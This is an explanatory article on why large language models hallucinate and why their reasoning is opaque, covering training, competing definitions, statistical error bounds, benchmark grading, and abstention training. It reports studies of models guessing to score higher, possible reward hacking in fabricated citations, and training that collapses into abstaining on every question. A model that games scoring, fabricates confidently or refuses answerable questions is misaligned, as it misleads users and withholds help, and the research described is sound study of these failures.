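# Hallucination and opacity in large language models, and why people who know about them still rely on the models

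## What language models do, and what "hallucination" and "opacity" mean

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They take in text and produce text, including answers, summaries, essays and computer code. They have had two limits since they became available to the public. A model sometimes produces a statement that sounds right but is false, which researchers call hallucination. Neither the people who use a model nor the people who build it can fully follow how it reached a given answer, which researchers call opacity. Many people know about both limits and still rely on the models, sometimes for work in which a wrong answer has serious consequences.

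### From a question to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written p(next token | all tokens so far). The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine this calculation. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them.

Training sets these parameters automatically, in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a program goes through an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers of a research paper of the same name, stresses that the model receives only examples of fluent language. In the second stage, post-training, developers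 train the model further on example answers to instructions and on human raters' preferences between answers. This changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing post-training as a removable filter over a neutral core. After training, the parameters stay fixed, even when people chat with the model.

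The product people use is built around the model and adds standing instructions that the user does not see, safety filters, often web search and other tools, and sometimes stored notes about the user. Information can therefore be in the model's parameters, in the text of the current conversation, or in outside storage from which the product copies passages into the conversation. Lin attributes much of the confusion about what chatbots "remember" to a failure to distinguish these three places.

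In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt requested a day and month, and only if known. On three attempts in May 2025, the model output 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

The product turns the question into tokens and passes them to the model, which computes a probability for each possible next token. Digits become likely because the answer should be in digits. If thousands of web pages had given this birthday, one date would probably hold most of the probability. The model gets "The capital of France is Paris" right for the same reason. Fisher (2024) explains in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that the training text is consistent enough that the most likely words are often also the true ones.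 For an obscure birthday, many dates can be about equally likely. A decoding rule then picks a token. It may always take the most likely one, or draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Suppose it draws "03". The product appends "03" to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the date is complete. On the next attempt, the rule draws a different token and the answer is a date in June.

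No step in this loop looks anything up. The probabilities measure how well a piece of text continues other text, and "03-07" fits well after a question about a birthday. The request to answer only if the date is known is also text. It can make "I don't know" more likely, to the extent that training has taught that response, but it does not trigger a check of whether the date is known.

A product can add a checking step, such as searching the web before the model answers or running code the model wrote. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, a system that pairs a language model with a program that scores each candidate solution. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in most cases and improved on several. This check happens outside text generation and works because a program can score the output. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before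 the final answer. This gives them a chance to catch a mistake, though they generate the reasoning by the same process as the answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that simply training a model to fit the distribution of language leads to hallucination. Producing text one token at a time is not itself the cause, and they point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### Which errors count

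OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Plausibility matters because gibberish is unlikely to mislead anyone. The definition doesn't specify a cause. It is roughly what most people mean by the word, but researchers arrived at this meaning indirectly, and some reject it.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to work on machine translation around 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Two terms from that period are still in use. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text the model was given. An extrinsic hallucination originally meant a statement that the source could neither confirm nor refute, but Kalai and colleagues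 now use the term for statements that contradict the training data or the outside world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction between conflict with the prompt and conflict with world knowledge.

The division affects how a reader can check for errors. Liu and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a company exceeded analysts' revenue expectations, although it missed them in the original article. Anyone who has the article can catch this error. Nothing in the birthday question contradicts the answer 3 July, so the reader has to check the date in another source.

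The definitions differ on outdated knowledge. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter, factuality. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. If the model is instead given a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and is asked where the document places them, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination by this definition, even though the Games were in fact held there. OpenAI's definition would count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, but would not obviously count the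 Paris answer as one if it is taken as a statement about the world.

Bang and colleagues have a good reason for the split, because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it lacks information prevents inventions but adds no knowledge, while giving it current documents corrects outdated answers. The choice of definition also determines what a test measures. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same split, so it uses one set of tests for conflicts with supplied text and another for the rest. However, the narrower definition is hard for someone reading an answer to apply, because few outsiders can inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia, and when they wanted questions that no training data could answer, they had to ask about invented things, such as a nonexistent Hong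 Kong bookstore. An outdated answer also misleads a person who acts on it just as badly as an invented one does. The broad definition, which covers any plausible but false statement whatever its source, therefore suits the user's problem better.

It does include some mistakes that have little to do with missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it returned 2 or 3; the answer is 1. They class this as an intrinsic hallucination because the word is in the prompt. The model had everything it needed but processed it incorrectly, perhaps partly because models receive text as tokens that can span several letters. Liu and colleagues also distinguish planning errors from hallucinations. A model operating a web browser makes a planning error if it understands the page but chooses a poor action, and it hallucinates if it reports clicking a button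 that does not exist.

Their own proposal is to make every evaluator state the standard of truth. The evaluator specifies a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that the model can see, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. The evaluator then splits the output y into its separate claims, C(y). For an input x, the output hallucinates if and only if

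∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T<sub>W,P</sub>(x, c) = false,

where T marks each claim as true, false or unknown. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. If P gives the passage priority, that is a hallucination; if P gives the real world priority, it is correct. A boast that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little until somebody has said which.

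Liu and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, leaving out cases in which training has pushed a model towards a confident answer despite its uncertainty. Their formula can't make this distinction because it tests only the output, so the three birthdays satisfy it whatever produced them. To apply the stricter reading, an evaluator would have to know what went on inside the model.

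The text of a false answer also can't show whether the model is deliberately deceiving the reader. A lie, in the ordinary sense, is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead, and it can read exactly like an honest mistake. Evidence of deception has to come from the model's internal computation or from its behavior across many situations. Calling a false answer a hallucination implies nothing about intent.

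### The quarrel over the word

"Hallucination" suggests faulty perception, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the models' error has little in common with human hallucination. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without meaning to deceive. That term fits the birthday example better, though it still compares the model to a mind with memories.

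In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater suggested a harsher word for the output of language models, "bullshit". They took the term from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes the bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth, from the liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. They argued that a language model counts as indifferent because it has no concern for whether its output is true, and that its output is therefore at least "soft" bullshit, the kind produced without any intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. On this account false answers are not a malfunction, because the same indifferent process produces the true ones.

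Fisher accepts much of this but finds a gap in it. If a model has no intentions, it is doubtful that it says anything, just as wind in the trees does not say "shhh", and something that says nothing cannot bullshit. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" by procedure rather than attitude, as issuing a statement in response to a factual question without having assessed whether it is true or false. Plain next-word generation fits this definition, but a system that checks its draft against outside sources before releasing it does not, even if the sources are poor and the answer turns out false. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. It made up a story about a garden party in the summer of 1992, with a misstep and a good-natured smile. In November it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record.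 Other users could still get the false story, as Fisher notes, so the episode illustrates what a safeguard might do but is poor evidence that one was in place.

Fisher's reply has held up in one respect, because products now commonly combine the model with search and other tools. Lin argues that one cannot determine what such a system can do from a fact about next-token prediction alone. It is less clear whether searching amounts to assessing the truth, since the model receives the retrieved page as more text and, as Liu and colleagues observe, may still misread it.

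A simpler objection to replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" is that "bullshit" names a process, so it covers right and wrong answers alike. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* reports a similar view from Rebecca Parsons of the consultancy Thoughtworks, who says that language models produce only hallucinations, some of which people find useful. Even if that is right, people need another word for the false answers in order to count them. Liu and colleagues think it unrealistic to replace a term as entrenched as "hallucination". The term does little harm as a label for false output, provided that nobody takes it to explain how that output arises.

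### Opacity, and why it makes hallucination worse

A system is opaque to a person who needs to understand how it reached an output but cannot. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) divides opacity into three forms. The paper dealt with spam filters, credit scoring and search rankings, but the division also applies to language models.

One form of opacity is secrecy by the owner. A company may withhold a model's weights, training data and hidden instructions. Lin points out that when the weights are closed, an outsider cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. Because DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, outsiders could tell that some of its political censorship was in the weights and some was in the official app's filters. Independent groups reduced the censorship in the weights by further training or editing.

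Burrell's second form of opacity comes from the observer's lack of technical skill. Publishing a model's weights does not make it less opaque to a lawyer or a nurse who has never studied machine learning. People with the time could learn the necessary skills.

The third form of opacity comes from the scale and nature of the computation, and it remains even for an expert with full access. Reading DeepSeek-V3's parameters at one per second would take about 19,000 years and explain very little, because the numbers don't correspond to rules that an engineer wrote. Training produced values that predict text well, and nothing in that objective favors values that match the steps of human reasoning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain outputs from the internal computation, has recovered some of the structure. A model can therefore be opaque to its users for all three reasons and to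 its developers for the third.

Hallucination and opacity are harder to deal with together than separately. Most people could not explain how a pocket calculator works, but this causes them little trouble because the answers are right. A colleague's spreadsheet may well contain errors, but a reader can trace the formulas back to the bad cell. A language model's answer may be wrong, and the reader has to judge it without being able to trace how the model produced it.

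The signs of error that a user can see vary in reliability. Repeating the question exposed the false birthday because the model gave different dates. It would have helped much less with the letter count, since DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Fluency is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because pretraining teaches a model to write fluently whether or not the content is true. If the user asks for an explanation, the model generates it through the same loop, and the explanation may or may not report what led to the answer. The remaining option is to compare the answer with an independent source, which takes some of the time the user hoped to save.

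## How training leads models to state falsehoods with confidence

Kalai and colleagues give the fullest account of why a language model invents a birthday instead of admitting that it doesn't know. They prove that pretraining produces errors for statistical reasons, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could then teach the model to hold back when it is unsure, but they argue that it often doesn't because the tests on which developers compete give no credit for holding back. Several groups have since changed these incentives to test the effect.

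### From writing answers to judging them

Writing a true answer requires avoiding the false ones, so it is at least as hard as telling true answers from false ones. If nothing in the training text distinguishes a person's real birthday from other dates, no model trained on that text can reliably produce the right date. Kalai and colleagues make this argument precise by using a language model to classify answers as true or false, and relating its classification errors to the errors it makes when writing answers.

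The judge's task is called Is-It-Valid. For a prompt c, such as a request for someone's birthday, the plausible responses divide into a set V<sub>c</sub> of valid ones and a set E<sub>c</sub> of errors. An examiner tosses a coin. On heads, the examiner shows the judge a response from the training data, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. On tails, the examiner shows the judge a response picked at random from the errors. The judge labels the response valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/min|E<sub>c</sub>|, and invalid otherwise. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person, the cutoff is 1/364.

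For any base model, meaning a model that has been through pretraining only, the following then holds:

err ≥ 2·err<sub>iiv</sub> − max|V<sub>c</sub>| / min|E<sub>c</sub>| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the judge labels wrongly.
- max|V<sub>c</sub>| is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, and min|E<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of errors for any prompt.
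- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all the responses above the cutoff, add up the probability that the model gives them, and compare it with their total probability in the training distribution. The absolute difference is δ.

The factor of 2 is needed because a coin flip decides whether each example in the judge's test is valid or an error, so each kind makes up only half the test. Both kinds of mistake by the judge correspond to false output from the model. When the judge accepts an error, the model is giving that error a probability above the cutoff and will sometimes write it. When the judge rejects a valid response, the model is giving that response too little probability. Since probabilities add up to one, the missing share has gone to other responses, nearly all of which are errors if errors greatly outnumber valid responses. The subtracted terms allow for missing probability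 that doesn't add to the errors because it has gone to other valid responses below the cutoff or, in a miscalibrated model, above the cutoff.

For birthdays there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the judge mislabels 10% of its examples and δ is 0.01. Then

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.18.

The model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time, although its training text contained no wrong dates. This lower bound is close to the true error rate. For example, a model might know nobody's birthday, always answer, and spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Every date then falls just below the cutoff, so the judge rejects them all and mislabels the valid half of its examples. If the training data also always gave a date, δ is zero and the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

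All of this depends on δ being small. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never errs, and neither does one that only recites error-free training documents. The theorem allows both because their δ is large. The first, for example, puts all its probability on a reply that is much less common in the training text. Pretraining pushes a model away from such behavior because the standard objective, cross-entropy loss, penalizes giving low probability to the text that actually occurs. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probabilities of all above-cutoff responses by a factor s, then rescaling the total back to one. The slope of the loss at s = 1 has size δ, so if δ is not zero, the loss could be lowered by a slight adjustment that further training could make. A well-trained base model should therefore have a small δ and, as a result, make errors. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4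 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this. They show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards some outputs over others.

### Facts that appear only once

The judge does badly on birthdays because they follow no pattern that would let it infer one from others. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts them with systematic facts, whose truth follows from underlying rules. For arbitrary facts, the training text contains a clue to how often a model will have to guess.

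An estimator that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 helps explain why models state falsehoods. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 birds and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet in the log. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of logged birds whose species was seen exactly once. If 50 of the 1,000 birds are the only ones of their species, the chance is about 5%. A log with many one-off sightings has probably missed many species.

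Kalai and Vempala carried this over to facts, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to "I don't know" replies. The singleton rate is sr = |S|/N, where S is the set of prompts that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, and N is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In full, with at least 99% probability,

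err ≥ sr − 2/min|E<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The third term allows for sampling luck. It is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million, so the bound is useful only for large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate can be as low as roughly the singleton rate, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest achievable for facts of this kind.

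The number of singletons indicates how many facts of the same sort never appeared in the training text, though the singletons themselves are not necessarily the facts that the model gets wrong. A calibrated model still produces dates for the people whose birthdays are missing, about as often as the training text would, but it has no information for choosing the right ones. Einstein's birthday is safe because it is repeated so often. The missing birthdays are in the long tail of rarely mentioned ones, which also includes the birthday of someone whose only mention is an obituary.

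Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the main experimental test of the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film records from the IMDb database, and varied how often records repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to produce a larger share of false records, but the result is compatible with the theory because miscalibration also grew with the share of facts seen once, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. The exact coefficients shifted with the type of model and data, and Miao and Kearns treat the formula as a qualitative guide.

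They also deliberately made models less calibrated. They trained small transformer models (the architecture behind current chatbots) on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage, which made the models overconfident about those people. In a model called T5-Small, with 27.65% singletons, hallucination in free generation fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. The theorem leaves open this trade of worse calibration for less hallucination. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. These are small models from around 2019. The published article also lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology, which are the initials and affiliations of the two researchers who proposed the theory, so the study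 isn't quite an independent test of it.

Evidence from larger models is thinner. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 pairs of fictional people, in which only the frequency of certain name and keyword combinations changed between training runs. That change alone could alter which of two people a model later preferred as the answer. This is good evidence that exposure matters, though it doesn't test the floor. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no effect of frequency. It tested models on the numeric codes that SNOMED CT, a catalogue of clinical concepts, assigns to conditions and procedures. Models invented codes for common concepts almost as often as for rare ones, with a correlation of −0.04. But the study measured how common a concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a diagnosis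 can be routine in hospitals while its code seldom appears in training text. The finding therefore counts against a loose version of the theory ("models err on rare topics") more than against the theorem.

Kalai and Vempala's bound also has a mathematical weakness. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under some of the original assumptions, the bound's error term grows with the training corpus until the bound guarantees nothing. The paper proves a replacement bound, so this weakness does not imply that enough data would cure hallucination. Under the new bound, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data must hallucinate at a rate comparable to that probability, however large the corpus.

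### Errors with other causes

DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", an error that Kalai and colleagues attribute to a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent the task or has not fitted it well. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, reliably gets the correct count of 1. It spells the word out letter by letter, which avoids the problem of receiving it as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K. Assuming the two models had similar training data, V3's error did not come from missing facts or any other fault in that data.

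The same formula covers this case, because a poor language model is also poor at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s and chose each word based only on the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of" to choose what comes next. It has no basis for choosing "her mind" in one case and "his mind" in the other, so it must get at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it is trained on.

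False statements in the training text also cause errors. The theorem assumes there are none, so real models should do worse than the bound. Post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Models can also err on questions unlike anything in their training data. For example, some models can get "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" wrong, possibly because the training text rarely contains the question in that form. Other tasks, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard for any system to compute.

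*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers another explanation, based on limited memory. A model with limited storage has to compress what it knows, and the most efficient compression leaves it highly confident in some false statements as well as the true ones. In an experiment with a network of about 15,000 parameters, hallucination rose sharply when training put more weight on recognizing facts. If this holds for large models, they would still make some confident errors about facts that appeared in training. Both explanations can be true, since a model can lack some facts and store others imperfectly. It can also fail to use facts it has stored.

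### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Results like these have encouraged the view that hallucination will never go away. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known argument for this view, defining hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable function that gives the correct output for every input. No model can learn every such function, because for any list of models one can construct a function that differs from each of them on at least one input. A model that people use as a general problem solver must therefore hallucinate on some input.

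Kalai and colleagues reply that a language model need not hallucinate, because it can abstain. A database of stored questions and answers, joined to a calculator, could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else, without ever hallucinating. Recognizing ignorance doesn't require a powerful model either. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge how far to trust its answer. The theorem about pretraining is consistent with this, because it applies to calibrated base models. A model that never errs must be poorly calibrated (have a large δ), which developers can accept in post-training.

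Each side is right under its own definition of hallucination. Xu and colleagues require the correct output for every input, so an abstention counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response. Their definition fits the harm better, since people can look elsewhere when they get no answer but may not realize they should when they get a false one.

The reply leaves open how much such a model could still answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that declining every question trivially prevents hallucination, and examines how large a class of questions a hallucination-free system can be guaranteed to answer. The impossibility proofs may also matter little in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that errors must exist on some inputs but concludes, as summarized in *On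 the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), that they can become statistically negligible with training data of sufficient quality and quantity.

How often existing models abstain depends only partly on how much they know. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the facts in 38.8% of their responses. But Llama abstained much more often, and it hallucinated in 30.0% of all responses, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Frequent abstention also leaves many questions unanswered, and on the same test GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

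### Why models guess when they could abstain

Kalai and colleagues attribute confident falsehoods to the way models are graded. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess therefore never scores below an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. A guess at an unknown birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while an abstention has none. Suppose Model A answers "I don't know" whenever it would have to guess, and Model B is identical except that it guesses. Model B will score higher on average, so a developer who selects models by their scores will tend to keep Model B.

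Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks for this kind of grading (GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam). Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". WildBench, in which a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, may give some credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may score below a "fair" response that contains hallucinations. Several of the others also use language models as graders, which may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer as correct.

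Their remedy is an old one from human exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Each test question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, since a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure, the target changes the best choice:

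| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The September 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3.)

Several national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties, and hallucination researchers had already tried them on models. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes. First, the instructions should state the confidence target, because a model has no way to adjust its caution to an unstated penalty, and developers would keep arguing about the right setting. Second, mainstream benchmarks should adopt the target, since another specialized hallucination test would do little to offset the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They call a model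 behaviorally calibrated if it adjusts its abstentions to whatever target it is given. They concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It counts a biography with one false date as an error, the same as one with ten.

OpenAI's summary of the paper illustrates the incentive with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. In September 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, both below the 0 that a program would score by replying "I don't know" to every question. The two models differ in more than their willingness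 to abstain, so the comparison cannot show that grading produced the gap.

The theory of post-training, like that of pretraining, rests on reasoning. Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, called it "entirely theoretical". OpenAI says in its own summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The theory lacks evidence that the rewards used in training, rather than a general lack of knowledge, make models fabricate.

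*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether training leads models to invent references, using a plan registered before any model was given a question. The study put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models from before, during and after post-training. Overall, fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Explicitly asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate far more and base models slightly less, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two changes. A control prompt that asked only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

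The more informative comparison was between questions whose real source was too obscure for the model to have memorized and questions for which no source existed. A model that fabricates from ignorance should behave the same way on both, while a model responding to reward should treat them differently. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but found no such pattern in the original twelve versions or in a later set of fifteen. Post-trained models may just be better at doing what the prompt asks, including supplying citations they don't have. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and he concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training. Some of the study's fabrication rates are also upper limits, because the automated judge sometimes failed to find real works.

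Other researchers have changed the reward, though for short factual answers rather than citations. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two reward schemes in a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When wrong answers and abstentions both earned −1, training did not favor abstaining over answering wrongly, and abstention soon fell to nearly zero. When abstentions earned 0 and wrong answers −1, the model kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions. This is the most direct support for the incentive argument, because the comparison changed the grading rule itself.

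### What abstention training costs

Rewards can also make a model more cautious. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely abstained to begin with. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about entities of varying popularity, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On the questions it still attempted, its accuracy on PopQA was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before training, and its accuracy on GPQA was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. The trained model gave wrong answers to about 27% of all PopQA questions, whereas the original model got most of them wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, because the trained model declined some questions it would have got right.

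The size of the reward for abstaining affects how much performance a model loses in exchange for fewer wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can cut wrong answers considerably without severe damage to performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1, which look reasonable, could cause an irreversible collapse into abstention. Early in training, many questions yield only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain because abstaining earns the better reward. Once all its responses to a question are abstentions, there is no difference in reward left to learn from. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which deals with models that search the web, adjusts the reward instead of fixing it. Its method gives a smaller reward for refusing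 a question that the model can often answer, and subtracts more when refusals risk becoming too common.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the proposed penalty can cause the collapse. The penalty works as intended for a rational test-taker, but in a neural network the parameters that make it decline hard questions also affect its response to easy ones. If answering everything loses points on average during training, as it would have for o4-mini on SimpleQA, the model drifts towards abstaining on every question. Reinforcement learning normally includes a term that pulls the model back towards its starting point. Che and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, this pull and the reward signal both fade as abstention becomes total, so neither stops the drift. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards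 zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

They confirmed this in Qwen2.5 models. On 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter version answered correctly 94 to 97% of the time when forced to reply, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the probability stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter version stopped answering just as quickly, but after about 6,000 steps it began answering many of the questions again. A subtler distortion occurs in a popular variant of the method that rescales rewards within each group. Once answers become rare, the size of the penalty no longer affects the calculation, so a model meant to answer only above 82% confidence would learn to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

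Che and colleagues deliberately built training mixtures in which a model that answered every question would lose points. They see no conflict with the success of *TruthRL*, which used a penalty of only 1 and may well have had an easier mixture of questions. Their results are a warning about strict penalties on hard questions, but they don't weaken the case for penalizing errors in benchmarks, since a test score need not be used as a training reward.

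Training a model with explicit confidence targets does not always teach it to follow them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model with the instruction that Kalai and colleagues propose, choosing a new confidence target t at random for each training example. The trained model's refusals and errors hardly varied with the target, so it had learned one general level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) describes a later method that enables models to adapt their decisions to the target they are given.

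An alternative is to have the model answer every question and decide afterwards which answers to show. Che and colleagues trained a model to do this and to report its confidence, with separate rewards for correct answers and for accurate confidence. A cutoff determined which answers to show only once the system was in use. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the larger version ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026) proposes a similar design, on the grounds that abstention training ties each model to one answer rate, while a separate cutoff lets the operator choose the rate. Both designs need a confidence estimate that tracks whether the answer is right. Che and colleagues obtained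 theirs by using a small additional classifier to read the model's internal state, and did not test confidence that the model expresses in words.

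## What a model's internal signals reveal about whether it knows an answer

The classifier that Che and colleagues used to decide which answers to show was based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Unlike the parameters, activations change with every prompt. In many models they differ between questions the model can answer and questions it can't, so a model can give a false answer even when its activations contain signs that it doesn't know the right one. But the clearest differences are between familiar and unfamiliar names, and familiarity is a poor guide to whether the answer will be right.

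### Declining by default

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model handles names it has no information about. When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat format, the model continued with "pickleball". When asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it apologized and said it had no definite record of him. The researchers looked for what caused the second response.

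"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines a model's features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group, labeled "can't answer", seemed to switch on in any conversation between a person and the assistant, whatever the question. The model therefore declined by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened this tendency. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

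The researchers tested this account by changing features during the computation. When they turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned them down in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". Contrary to this account, turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so this mechanism is probably only part of what decides between an answer and a refusal.

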